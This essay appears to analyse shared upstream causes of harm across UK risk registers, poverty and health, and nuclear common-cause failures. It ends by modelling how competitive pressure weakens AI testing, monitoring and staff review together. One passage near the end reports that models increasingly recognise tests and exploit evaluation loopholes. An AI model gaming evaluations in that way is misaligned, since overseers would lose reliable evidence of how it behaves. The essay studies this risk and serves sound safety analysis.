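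The British government divides risks by how they unfold. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. For each, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They look two years ahead for deliberate attacks and five years ahead for everything else.

Chronic risks are continuing problems that wear down the economy, communities, the national way of life or security. In the 2023 register, the government counted AI among them, together with climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance. In 2025 it gave chronic risks their own publication, the Chronic Risks Analysis, which still included AI. Chronic risks are treated separately because emergency planners can prepare for a flood, but a problem that lasts for decades needs long-term policy.

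A hazard can also be a risk factor, so the distinction does not quite separate causes from harms. Antimicrobial resistance kills patients directly, and it also makes other emergencies worse because wounded people are more likely to die if their infections are hard to treat. A race between AI developers fits neither class comfortably, since it develops quickly but does most of its damage through other events.

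Officials accept that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely or more serious. Climate change, for example, brings more of the weather that causes floods and wildfires. But they give each acute risk a single score for likelihood and another for impact. If climate change has already made serious floods more likely, an accurate score for floods will reflect that without showing how much climate change contributed. Similarly, if officials raised the likelihood of a cyberattack because criminals had started using better AI models, readers would see the higher score but not the reason for it.

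The short time horizon also hides some of the effect. A cause that builds up over 30 years may barely change the chance of an emergency in the next five, even if it eventually matters more than anything else on the register.

### What it takes to change a ranking

A separate class prevents the double counting that the Delphi study invited. But it does not tell a government where to spend its money.

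In the earlier example of accidents and thefts, an assessor who only labels competition a factor in both would still rank theft first. Competition ranked higher, with 50 of the 70 units of harm depending on it, only because the example included the probabilities for a mild year.

Ord estimated how much total existential risk would fall without great power war, which is why war can be ranked among the existential risks. But his estimate doesn't divide that reduction between AI and pandemics, so it can't help someone responsible for only one of them.

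Where no estimate exists, an assessor can still work out how large the effect would have to be. Suppose a security programme would remove 30 units of harm by reducing thefts to their level in a mild year. For the same money, diplomats could try to negotiate an agreement that eases competition. Negotiating is the better choice only if it can be expected to remove more than 30 of the 70 units, or about 43% of the harm. If the diplomats had a 50% chance of success, a successful agreement would have to remove more than 60 units, which is more than competition caused.

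## Poverty as a cause of many diseases

The diplomats in the last example needed to know how much harm would disappear if competition eased, and nobody has measured that. Epidemiologists have studied the same question about poverty for decades. Poor people die younger than rich people of almost everything, so poverty looks like an upstream cause. Its effects are also easier to test than those of great power war, because researchers can give some people money or a home in a better neighbourhood and see whether their health improves.

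### The Whitehall studies

In the late 1960s, doctors examined 18,403 men aged 40 to 64 who worked for the British civil service in London. *Why Do Males in Scotland Die Younger than Those in England?* later compared them with Scottish men, but the London men became famous for a comparison between civil service grades, which ran from administrators at the top to messengers near the bottom. Men in every grade had steady jobs in the same city and could use the National Health Service.

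In 1978 Michael Marmot, Geoffrey Rose and colleagues reported on 17,530 of these men after seven and a half years. Men in the lowest grade had died of coronary heart disease at 3.6 times the rate of men in the highest, and the death rate rose with each step down in grade. A clerk with a secure job and a pension was not poor by most definitions, but he was still more likely to die of heart disease than his manager. Researchers therefore usually speak of socioeconomic status, a person's position on a scale of income, education and occupation, with poverty at the bottom.

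The junior men smoked more, exercised less and had higher blood pressure, but the gradient was still steep after the researchers allowed for these differences and for cholesterol and blood sugar.

In 1985 a second study, Whitehall II, enrolled 10,308 civil servants, this time including women. Researchers have used its data in many papers, such as *The effect of housing on the mental health of older people*. Its results on behaviour differed from those of the first study. *Health Behaviours, Socioeconomic Status, and Mortality* found that people in the lowest positions died at 1.62 times the rate of people in the highest, and that behaviours such as smoking, diet and exercise explained 75% of the association between position and mortality.

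Better measurement probably accounts for part of the change. In a 2010 analysis of the same civil servants, Silvia Stringhini and colleagues found that behaviour explained 42% of the association when they used only people's answers from the start of the study, and 72% when they added answers from later years. If researchers measure a mediator badly, the upstream cause will seem to act by some unknown route.

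*Health Behaviours, Socioeconomic Status, and Mortality* also covers a group of French workers. Their hazard ratio was 1.94, but behaviour explained only 19% of it. If these percentages refer to the logarithm of the hazard ratio, as they usually do in such analyses, adjusting for behaviour lowers the ratio from 1.62 to about 1.13 in London and from 1.94 to about 1.71 in France.

The London figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 44% to 149%. A figure above 100% means that junior staff would have the lower death rate if everyone behaved alike. But the French interval, 13% to 29%, is entirely below the London one. People lower down the scale died sooner in both places, but apparently for different reasons. A campaign that got everyone to smoke, eat and exercise alike might have closed most of the gap in London and hardly any of it in France.

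### Fundamental causes

In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, Link and Phelan (1995) argued that some social conditions stay connected with disease even when the risk factors in between change. They called these conditions fundamental causes. They complained that epidemiologists concentrated on causes close to the disease, such as diet and cholesterol, and neglected "what puts people at risk of risks". They also thought some epidemiologists had it backwards in treating social status as a mere proxy for the real causes.

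*Evolution of educational inequalities in site-specific cancer mortality among Belgian men*, a later study that applies the theory to cancer, lists four features of a fundamental cause:

1. It influences many diseases.
2. It does so through many risk factors.
3. It involves resources that people can use to reduce their risk.
4. Its association with ill health reappears over time.

Socioeconomic status clearly has the first feature. Link and Phelan cited evidence that low status was associated with all 14 major categories of cause of death.

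The third feature is meant to explain the rest. *Social conditions as fundamental causes of health inequalities* (2010) lists the resources as money, knowledge, prestige, power and beneficial social connections. They are flexible, in that people can use them against whatever is dangerous at the time. In Phelan and Link's (2015) examples, people with more resources are better able to avoid the places where cholera spreads and, when the danger is heart disease, to live healthily and get the best treatment.

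```
more resources → less exposure to cholera → longer life
more resources → better care of the heart → longer life
```

If a city provides clean water to everyone, rich and poor become equally safe from cholera. But better-off people tend to hear first about the next medical discovery and can more easily act on it, so a gap between rich and poor opens up in some other disease. Link and Phelan concluded that a policy aimed only at the current mechanisms will not end the effect of status on health.

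The clean water was still worthwhile. Suppose that over some period 4% of poor people and 2% of rich people died of cholera, and 2% and 1% died of heart disease. Once clean water ends the cholera deaths, poor people still die at twice the rate of rich people, but their death rate has fallen from 6% to 2%, and the gap between rich and poor has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 1. Someone who wants fewer deaths should be delighted, though someone who looks only at the ratio will miss the improvement.

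The fourth feature makes a fundamental cause a special kind of upstream cause. If a condition raises several hazards through a few fixed mechanisms, a government can permanently stop it from doing so by blocking them. If the condition is fundamental, new mechanisms will keep appearing, and the government will have to keep finding and blocking them. Anyone who hopes to protect a mediator in the AI race, such as testing time, would want to know whether the race is a fundamental cause.

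The theory depends on status affecting health, but illness can also lower a person's status, since sick people lose jobs and leave school early. Link and Phelan described several ways to tell the two effects apart. One is to look at misfortunes that illness could not have caused, such as a plant closure. Car workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were more likely to suffer mental health problems than those whose plant stayed open.

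A study in Israel, which Link and Phelan also discussed, compared ethnic groups that had different social advantages but the same socioeconomic status. It suggested that low status contributed to depression in women and to substance abuse in men. For schizophrenia, however, the evidence favoured the opposite explanation, that the illness lowers people's status. Because the direction of causation seems to differ between illnesses, an assessor who counted every association as harm done by poverty would overestimate that harm.

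### Deaths that resources cannot prevent

If people with high status live longer because they use their resources to avoid danger, as the theory claims, those resources should help much less against diseases that nobody knows how to avoid. Phelan, Link and colleagues, in *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality* (2004), tested this prediction on 370,930 respondents to an American population survey, using death records from the next nine years. As predicted, the association between status and mortality was stronger for the more preventable causes of death.

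Later research fits too. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* reports that relative inequalities were largest for deaths that people could avoid by changing their behaviour and, to a lesser extent, for deaths that health care or injury prevention could have averted.

This is fairly good evidence that something about high status helps people avoid preventable deaths, but much weaker evidence about what that something is. Patience, for example, might help a person both win promotion and keep taking their pills. In that case, preventable deaths would still show the steeper gradient, but equalizing incomes would not flatten it.

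Monasteries offer a rough check, because monks from different backgrounds eat the same food and live under the same roof. *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks* reports, as one would guess, no such gradient. If patience fully explained the gradient, patient monks should still have outlived impatient ones, and status before entry should still have predicted mortality. But men who choose to become monks are unusual, and perhaps a strict timetable makes up for a lack of patience.

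### Causes that everyone shares

All this evidence comes from comparing people who have more of something with people who have less. Geoffrey Rose, who had worked on the first Whitehall study, pointed out in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that such comparisons cannot detect a cause that everyone shares.

Rose imagined a country where everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people there would find no difference in smoking and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. In a sense they would be right, because genes would largely explain which smokers got it, but the researchers would still not know why the country had so much lung cancer.

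Rose therefore asked separately why some people in a population have high blood pressure and why one population has more of it than another. He compared London civil servants with Kenyan nomads. The spread of blood pressure looked similar in the two groups, but the whole range was higher in London. The causes of differences among Londoners may have little to do with the difference between London and Kenya.

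To find a cause that everyone in a population shares, researchers have to compare that population with another, or with itself at another time. These comparisons are harder to trust than comparisons within one population, because places like London and rural Kenya differ in many ways. But restricting a study to one population can remove the variation in the shared cause. The leading AI developers are all in the same race, so comparing them with one another can miss its effects.

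Rose also concluded that lowering everyone's risk can prevent as much disease as treating only the people at highest risk. Suppose 50,000 people with very high blood pressure each have a 10% chance of a stroke, and another 950,000 people each have a 1% chance. The first group will have 5,000 strokes and the second 9,500. Even if doctors prevented every stroke in the first group, most of the strokes would still happen. Cutting everyone's risk by a little more than a third would prevent just as many, although hardly anyone in the larger group would notice a benefit.

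### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists often summarise the importance of a cause as an attributable fraction. This is the share of an outcome that would disappear if someone removed the cause and left the rest of the causal structure alone. For a cause that people either have or don't have, the usual formula is

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of the population exposed to the cause. RR is the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else.

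Take a population of 1,000 in which 40% of people are poor and poverty triples the risk of some disease, so p = 0.4 and RR = 3. Say that 1% of people who aren't poor get the disease. Then 6 of the 600 people who aren't poor will get it, as will 12 of the 400 poor people, for a total of 18. If nobody were poor, 1% of the whole population would get it, or 10 people. Ending poverty would prevent 8 of the 18 cases, which is 44%. The formula gives the same answer:

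0.4 × 2 / (1 + 0.4 × 2) = 0.8 / 1.8 = 44%

Of the 18 patients, 12 were poor, but 4 of those 12 would have become ill anyway, so poverty accounts for 8 of the 18 cases, which is less than half.

The fraction can be calculated from any relative risk, including one with no causal meaning. If part of the threefold risk arose because sick people become poor, and poverty itself raised the risk by only 50%, the causal RR would be 1.5 and the fraction would fall from 44% to 17%. Most disputes about how much disease poverty causes are about RR.

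The formula also illustrates Rose's point. When everyone is exposed, p = 1 and the fraction is (RR − 1)/RR. With an RR of 3 this is 67%, the highest it can be for that RR. But nobody can measure RR within that population, because there are no unexposed people to compare with. A study of individuals there will therefore miss the cause, even though this is where it can do the most harm.

Attributable fractions can overlap, like the contributions of Ord's risk factors, so they can add up to more than 100%. For example, phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that can cause severe brain damage because the child cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most protein-rich food. The damage requires both the faulty genes and an ordinary diet, and doctors can largely prevent it by putting the baby on a special diet soon after birth. So roughly 100% of the damage is attributable to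 the genes, and roughly 100% to the diet.

In most diseases, the causes vary from case to case, but the fractions of cases that removing each cause would prevent can still add up to more than 100%. Suppose that out of 100 cases of a lung disease, 50 required both poverty and an infection, 20 required poverty but not the infection, 10 required the infection but not poverty, and 20 required neither. Ending poverty would prevent 70 cases and ending the infection would prevent 60. These fractions add up to 130%, but doing both would prevent only 80 cases.

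A chain of causes produces the same overlap. If poverty leads someone to smoke, and smoking gives them cancer, then removing either would have prevented the cancer, so the case counts toward both fractions. Each fraction correctly measures the share of cases that removing one cause would prevent, but if that share is 70% for one cause, the other causes can still account for more than 30%.

### Where the Global Burden of Disease study puts poverty

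The Global Burden of Disease study is the best-known attempt to calculate such fractions for the whole world. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation coordinates it. The 2023 edition, published in 2025, attributes deaths and illness to 88 risk factors, including high blood pressure, smoking, air pollution and unsafe water.

Poverty isn't one of the 88 risk factors. The researchers do have a Socio-demographic Index, which combines a country's income per person, average years of schooling and fertility rate among women under 25. They use it to group countries and to improve estimates where data are scarce, but they don't attribute any deaths to a low score.

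The researchers had reasonable grounds for leaving poverty out. To calculate a fraction, they need to know which level of exposure carries the least risk. That level is zero for smoking, but it is not obvious for income. They also need relative risks that apply across countries, and the comparison of London with France suggests that status affects health through different mechanisms in different places.

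The researchers do have a method for overlaps among the factors they include. If two factors act independently and their relative risks multiply, the joint fraction is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b are the separate fractions. Two factors at 44% each would jointly account for 69% of cases instead of 88%. When one factor acts through another, as obesity partly acts through high blood pressure, the researchers first discount the part that passes through the mediator. They could in principle treat poverty the same way, but they would need to know how much of its effect passes through each of the other 88 factors.

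Leaving out the upstream cause is sensible for a health minister, who can learn from the study how many deaths are due to high blood pressure and do something about it. But it is a serious gap for a finance minister who wants to know whether a cash benefit would save lives, because the study doesn't answer that question.

### An experiment with housing vouchers

Answering the finance minister's question requires an experiment. One of the largest is Moving to Opportunity, which the US housing department began in 1994 in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. It enrolled about 4,600 families with children from public housing in very poor neighbourhoods and assigned them by lottery to three groups. One group received a rent voucher valid only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%, along with help finding a home. Another received an ordinary voucher without this restriction.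 The control group received no voucher.

*Neighborhoods, Obesity, and Diabetes* (Jens Ludwig and colleagues, 2011) reports measurements of the women's health 10 to 15 years later. In the control group, about 18% of women had a body mass index of 40 or more (extreme obesity), and about 20% had blood sugar in the diabetic range. Among women offered the restricted voucher, these proportions were 3.4 and 4.3 percentage points lower. About half of those women used the voucher to move, so the effect on those who did was probably around twice as large.

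These effects are substantial, but the experiment's results were mixed. The voucher made no clear difference to obesity defined as a body mass index of 30 or more. Other research on the experiment found that the women were less depressed but no less likely to have high blood pressure. The ordinary voucher had no clear effect on extreme obesity or diabetes.

The children's results are more troubling. In 2014 Ronald Kessler and colleagues reported on their mental health as teenagers. Girls whose families received the ordinary voucher had less depression than girls in the control group (6.5% against 10.9%). Boys whose families received the restricted voucher had more depression than boys in the control group (7.1% against 3.5%) and more post-traumatic stress disorder (6.2% against 1.9%). The same upstream intervention therefore seems to have reduced one health problem in mothers and increased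 others in their sons. An assessor who assumed that bad neighbourhoods affect health only by making it worse would have missed the harm to the boys.

Moving to Opportunity also did not raise the adults' earnings, so where the women's health improved, something about where they lived caused it. Researchers had to give people money to learn how income affects health.

### Two cash trials

Baby's First Years recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the US poverty line from 12 hospitals, shortly after they gave birth in 2018 and 2019. A computer assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20. The mothers could spend the money however they liked. The larger payment raised family income by about 18%.

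Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) reported the four-year results in *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health*. They had chosen five measures in advance: the mothers' anxiety, depression and body mass index, and the children's body mass index and general health. None showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. The mothers with more money were, if anything, slightly more anxious.

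Duncan and colleagues designed their trial to detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small. For four of the five measures, the 95% interval excludes an improvement that large, so the trial's size is unlikely to explain those results. An improvement of that size remains barely possible for the mothers' body mass index.

The lack of effect on health is consistent with the lack of effect on the factors through which money might improve it. The money had not reduced the mothers' stress or material hardship in the first three years, or led families to move to better neighbourhoods. *Unconditional Cash Transfers and Maternal Assessments of Children's Health, Nutrition, and Sleep* (Sperber, Gennetian and colleagues, 2023) found that two-year-olds in the higher-payment group ate more fresh produce, but their health and sleep were no better. Duncan and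 colleagues noted that the children did not cut down on sweets and sugary drinks, which they probably would have needed to do to lose weight.

The other trial, run by the non-profit OpenResearch, gave people much more. It paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40, and $50 a month to 2,000 others, for three years from November 2020. The participants lived in Texas and Illinois and had an average household income of $30,000, according to Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024). The first group's extra $950 a month was about 38% of that income.

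At the start, 29% of the participants had no health insurance and 27% had skipped care they needed because of the cost, so there was plenty of room for improvement. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) measured the outcome with surveys, blood tests and administrative records. In the first year, the people who received $1,000 were much less stressed and better able to afford food. By the second year the improvement in mental health had disappeared, and by the end of the programme they were no better able to meet their food needs than the control group.

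The recipients' physical health did not measurably improve. Miller and colleagues could rule out improvements of more than 0.02 standard deviations, a tiny amount, in both their overall index of physical health and an index of clinical measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The recipients did spend about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals and dentists more, so benefits may appear later. Deaths were too rare to estimate the effect on mortality precisely, and the interval includes a reduction of as much as 79%.

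Experts the researchers surveyed had expected the money to have a larger effect on health. The correlation between income and health also implies a larger effect, far outside the interval that the trial found. In the earlier notation, P(good health | higher income) is a poor guide to P(good health | do(higher income)), at least when the higher income lasts three years.

A later result from Baby's First Years is more encouraging. Raffington, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a randomized controlled trial of unconditional cash transfers*, examined chemical marks on DNA in the children's saliva. In adults, such marks help predict chronic disease and death. At age four, children in the higher-payment group appeared to be ageing more slowly, by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers had specified this outcome in advance.

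I put limited weight on this finding, though, because the interval runs from 0.32 down to 0.01, the mothers showed no such difference, and the measure had no detectable connection with the children's current health. The senior researchers described the differences as small and did not know whether they would last, according to *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging* (2026), a news item from Duke University's population research institute (DUPRI). *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on its main measure of the same children's brain activity.

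### What the trials imply for the theory

Someone who believes that poverty is a fundamental cause can reply that neither trial ended poverty. Three or four years of payments may do little to offset decades of hardship, especially if much of the damage happens in childhood and shows up in middle age. Both trials also overlapped with the pandemic, when the government was sending people money anyway. In 2021 the mothers in Baby's First Years were eligible for about $15,000 in expanded benefits, nearly four times the yearly total of the trial's larger payment.

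Cash is also only one of the resources on Link and Phelan's list. A monthly payment doesn't give anyone a degree, a respected job or a friend who is a doctor. If those matter more than money, a cash trial could show no health benefit and the theory could still be true.

That reply is fair, but if the theory's supporters can blame every failed intervention on the choice of resource, no trial can count against the theory. They would do better to say beforehand which change in which resource should improve which disease, and by when. Until they do, the theory may explain who gets sick but be of little use to a government trying to reduce disease.

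Evidence from outside the two trials is mixed. Miller and colleagues review studies in which income changed for reasons unrelated to health. Some measures of health improved when the United States expanded a tax credit for low-paid workers and when Native American tribes began to earn money from casinos. However, one study of retired people found that higher Social Security payments led to higher mortality. The tax credit also encourages people to work, as Duncan and colleagues point out, so its benefits may not come from income alone.

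Miller and colleagues conclude that an organisation that wants to improve poor people's health might do better to expand health insurance or make drugs cheaper. Both act on mediators. Cash may still be the better gift overall, because recipients can spend it on whatever they value most, which may not be their health. But on the evidence so far, a funder with three years to meet a health target should choose the downstream intervention, even if poverty is the larger cause.

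### Krieger's objection to "upstream"

In *Proximal, Distal, and the Politics of Causation* (2008), the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger argued against the whole vocabulary of "upstream" and "distal" causes because it confuses distance in space, distance in time, the level at which a cause operates and the strength of its effect. A law operates at a higher level than a cell, but that doesn't make it further from the patient, earlier or weaker.

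When a child lives in a flat with lead paint, in a city that doesn't make landlords remove it, the law, the landlord and the paint all affect the child at the same time. The river picture instead places the law far upstream, the landlord in the middle and the paint close to the child. Krieger also worried that calling a cause distant makes it easier to excuse the people responsible for it. She proposed that researchers drop such terms and talk explicitly about levels, pathways and power.

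Much of this is right, but a causal graph avoids most of these problems because its arrows don't represent distance. A cause can affect a disease both directly and through other causes, and a path with three arrows can represent a larger effect than a path with one. The earlier definition of an upstream cause doesn't depend on distance either.

The word also conveys an asymmetry that Krieger's levels don't, and that anyone choosing between interventions needs to know about. Making people richer might change how much they smoke, but getting them to stop smoking will do very little for their finances beyond saving them the price of cigarettes.

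The river picture fails when effects run in both directions, because a river flows only one way. Illness makes people poor, and poverty may then make them sicker. To show this in a graph whose arrows all run one way, the analyst has to date each variable, so that income this year affects health next year, which affects income the year after. A single "poverty" variable at the top would hide the loop.

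## Shared causes of failure in nuclear plants

A reactor has several safeguards against the same accident. When one cause disables several of them, possibly all, nuclear engineers call it a common-cause failure. These failures are a narrower problem than poverty and disease, and in some ways an easier one, because plants record how often their pumps and valves fail, separately and together.

### The Browns Ferry fire

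On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a lit candle to check for air leaks. The flame set fire to a temporary polyurethane seal around cables, according to a fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A draught drew the fire through the wall into the reactor building. The workers fighting it on their side of the wall did not realise it had spread, according to an NRC bulletin from that year.

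Thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). One reactor lost all of its emergency core cooling systems, which should keep the fuel from melting if normal cooling fails, and a second reactor lost many of them. Operators improvised another way to get water into the first reactor and prevented damage to it.

The fire reached the cables for both the reactor's safety systems and their backups. Lochbaum (2016) concluded in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that "a common cause can defeat multiple barriers".

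### Early attempts to count shared causes

*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of early reactor risk assessment, describes a calculation that a contractor made in the 1960s for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. The contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission came to attribute this huge error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents. Bartel's example is two pumps that both fail because someone maintained both incorrectly.

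In 1972 the commission began a much larger project, the Reactor Safety Study, under Norman Rasmussen of MIT. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors, an analysis of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Rasmussen's team relied on fault trees, which trace a failure, such as the loss of cooling water, back to the faults that could produce it. If any one of several rare faults would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities to get an approximate total. If two faults must both happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if the faults are independent.

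Engineers can include a shared cause in a fault tree when they know about it. If two pumps depend on one power cable, the cable's failure goes into the tree as a single fault that stops both. But nobody can list every bad batch of bearings or misleading manual, so the analysis must also account for the shared causes that the tree leaves out.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* included an appendix on "bounding techniques" for failures with a shared cause. Suppose two pumps each fail to start once in every 1,000 times they are needed. Both will fail once in a million times if the failures are independent, and once in 1,000 if the pumps always fail together. The true rate is probably between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

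The team published its draft, which had no figure for large electrical fires, seven months before the Browns Ferry fire. It added one to the final version and reported in the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) that this made no significant difference. The final estimate was 5 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years.

Rubel (1976), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw little evidence of serious efforts to apply formal methods to common-mode failures, an older name for common-cause failures, or even to identify them. A 1978 review for the NRC, as Bartel recounts, praised the Reactor Safety Study's methods but criticised its handling of fires, earthquakes and human error, each of which can disable several systems at once. The reviewers also thought the team had underestimated the uncertainty in its results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the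 study's executive summary.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers needed a usable number between the two bounds. The simplest way to get one is the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failures into those it suffers alone and those it shares with its twin. Let Q be the probability that one pump fails on demand, and β the fraction of its failures that also disable the other pump. Then

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

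The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that both pumps fail for separate reasons. With Q at 1 in 1,000 and β at 10%, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. Both pumps therefore fail about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times the rate calculated for independent pumps. Nearly all of the risk comes from shared failures, even though they make up only one in ten of each pump's failures.

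In the beta-factor model, adding a third identical pump lowers the probability of total failure by less than 1%, because a shared cause disables all three. If failures were independent, the third pump would make total failure a thousand times rarer. Halving β would nearly halve the probability. A plant might do that by buying its pumps from different manufacturers, putting them in separate rooms or having different crews maintain them.

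A bad batch of bearings might stop two pumps out of three, so it is crude to assume that a shared cause always disables every pump. Most American plant assessments now use finer models, including one based on alpha factors. An alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in which a given number of a group's members fail, such as exactly two out of three.

### Where the values come from

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures at American plants for the NRC. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts use this database to estimate alpha factors. They start with an estimate based on many kinds of component, then adjust it using the record for the kind they are studying.

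For pairs of motor-driven pumps, 1.07% of the events in which a pump fails to start involve both pumps. That corresponds to a β of about 2%, because 1,000 such events include about 1,011 pump failures, of which 21 are shared. The 10% in the example is rather high for these pumps. But even with a β of 2%, both pumps in the example would fail about once in 45,000 demands, 22 times as often as if they failed independently.

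The chance that both pumps fail also depends on the cause. When the cause is environmental, such as smoke, debris or extreme heat, both pumps fail in 3.47% of events, compared with 1.94% for human errors and 1.52% for design faults. An engineer who finds one pump full of debris therefore has more reason to worry about the other pump than an engineer who finds a worn part.

These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Ma and colleagues compared starting estimates for particular types of component with the general one. The estimates for pumps were 40–70% lower, and those for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, were two to three times higher. Adding the failure record usually narrows the gap, but the final estimates for pumps are still 10–70% lower than they would have been with the general starting estimate.

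Common-cause events at American plants have also become rarer, falling from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Only two events in those last four years were complete failures of every component in the group. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with fewer events to learn from.

### Importance measures

Once engineers have an estimate of total risk, they can rank faults by their effect on it. Suppose the two pumps in the example, with β at 10%, draw water from one tank, which is empty once in a million demands. Cooling fails if the tank is empty or both pumps fail. Three common measures of a fault's importance are:

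- **Birnbaum importance**, the probability of losing cooling if the fault is certain minus the probability if the fault is impossible.
- **Fussell-Vesely importance**, the share of the present risk that involves the fault.
- **Risk achievement worth**, the number of times greater the risk would be if the fault were certain.

| Fault | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
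|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared failure of both pumps | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 | 98% | 9,800 |
| Empty tank | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1% | 9,800 |
| One pump's separate fault | 9 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.8% | 9.8 |

The most likely fault in the table is the least important, because the other pump usually works. The tank contributes very little to the present risk, but letting it run dry would be disastrous. Fussell-Vesely importance therefore helps identify risk to remove, while risk achievement worth helps identify what must not get worse. The NRC report that defined risk achievement worth recommended it for that purpose, and recommended a separate measure, risk reduction worth, for choosing improvements.

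Fussell-Vesely importance is close to the attributable fraction in epidemiology, and the shares can likewise add up to more than 100%.

In almost every nuclear plant assessment, shared causes are the main reason that redundant systems are unavailable. Engineers who assessed a gas-cooled reactor estimated that fires in the cable room would cause the core to overheat about a third as often as all the other starting events they had analysed. Among rarer accidents, fires were a dominant cause of several different systems failing together.

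The exact ranking of components depends on choices that are hard to defend. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". Some plants treated a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 10% or its risk achievement worth was above 100. Others used different cut-offs, and nobody knew how these choices related to accident frequency.

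The advisers also warned that a group of components can matter a great deal even if no single member does, and that gaps in an assessment distort the rankings. For instance, an assessment that leaves out fires may give a low rank to a wall that separates two sets of cables.

### Three AI safeguards under pressure

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards on an AI system. Suppose a developer relies on three of them to prevent a serious misuse of its model: testing before release, automated monitoring of the model in use, and staff who investigate the monitor's alerts. When competitive pressure is high, the developer cuts the testing short, tunes the monitor to interrupt fewer customers, and leaves the staff with too many alerts. Assume, using invented numbers, that pressure is high 20% of the time, and that each safeguard fails 20% of the time when pressure is high and 5% of the time when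 it is low. Assume also that the safeguards fail independently at any given level of pressure.

On average, each safeguard fails 8% of the time (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%). An assessor who treated the three as independent would calculate the chance that all of them fail as

0.08³ = 0.051%

But the safeguards tend to fail at the same times, so the correct figure is

0.2 × 0.20³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.16% + 0.01% = 0.17%

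This is 3.3 times as high. Of the occasions when all three safeguards fail, 94% come in periods of high pressure.

A fourth safeguard of the same kind would cut the risk by a factor of about 5, to about 0.03%. That is a much bigger improvement than the third pump offered, because pressure makes each safeguard less reliable but not certain to fail. The assessor who assumed independence would still be too optimistic, expecting the risk to fall by a factor of 12.5.

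Protecting a safeguard from the pressure can lower the risk more than reducing the pressure itself. If high pressure became half as common, the risk would fall from 0.17% to 0.091%. Halving one safeguard's failure rate at both levels of pressure would lower the risk slightly further, to 0.085%. Protecting one safeguard from the pressure, perhaps by having an outside body run it, would be like moving the backup cables to another room. That safeguard would then fail 5% of the time at either level of pressure, and the risk would fall to 0.05%.

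The result also depends heavily on how much pressure changes the failure rates. Suppose each safeguard failed 10% of the time under high pressure and 7.5% under low pressure. The average would still be 8%, but all three would fail together 0.054% of the time, hardly more than the 0.051% for independent safeguards. So an assessor needs to show both that pressure affects every safeguard and that the effect is large.

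### What the plants have that AI developers lack

Nuclear analysts can estimate the size of such effects because they have years of records from pumps whose designs change slowly. AI developers have much less data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points to this lack of historical data and finds that published attempts to quantify AI risks tend to overlook dependencies between events. Developers also replace their models often, so a monitor's failure rate on last year's model may be a poor guide to its rate on this year's.

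Tests may not supply the missing data either. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This behaviour could be a shared cause of failure, since a model that recognises when it is being tested might pass several different tests for the same reason.

Standard plant models have struggled to include organisational causes, which is a bigger obstacle for anyone interested in race dynamics. The database that Ma and colleagues use sorts causes into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. The human group covers accidental actions, poor maintenance, inadequate procedures and failures to follow procedures, but the database has no code for production pressure. If managers hurry a repair and the crew makes mistakes on both pumps, an analyst would probably file the event under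 poor maintenance, which records the mediator in the causal graph but not the upstream cause.

Production pressure still raises β through the failures it contributes to, but β doesn't show how much of it is due to pressure, just as Britain's flood scores don't show how much climate change contributes to them. An analyst also can't use β to predict what would happen at a plant under unusually heavy pressure. The model with three AI safeguards avoids these problems by making pressure an explicit variable, as a Bayesian network (a causal graph with probabilities attached) would, but it can do so only because its numbers were invented.

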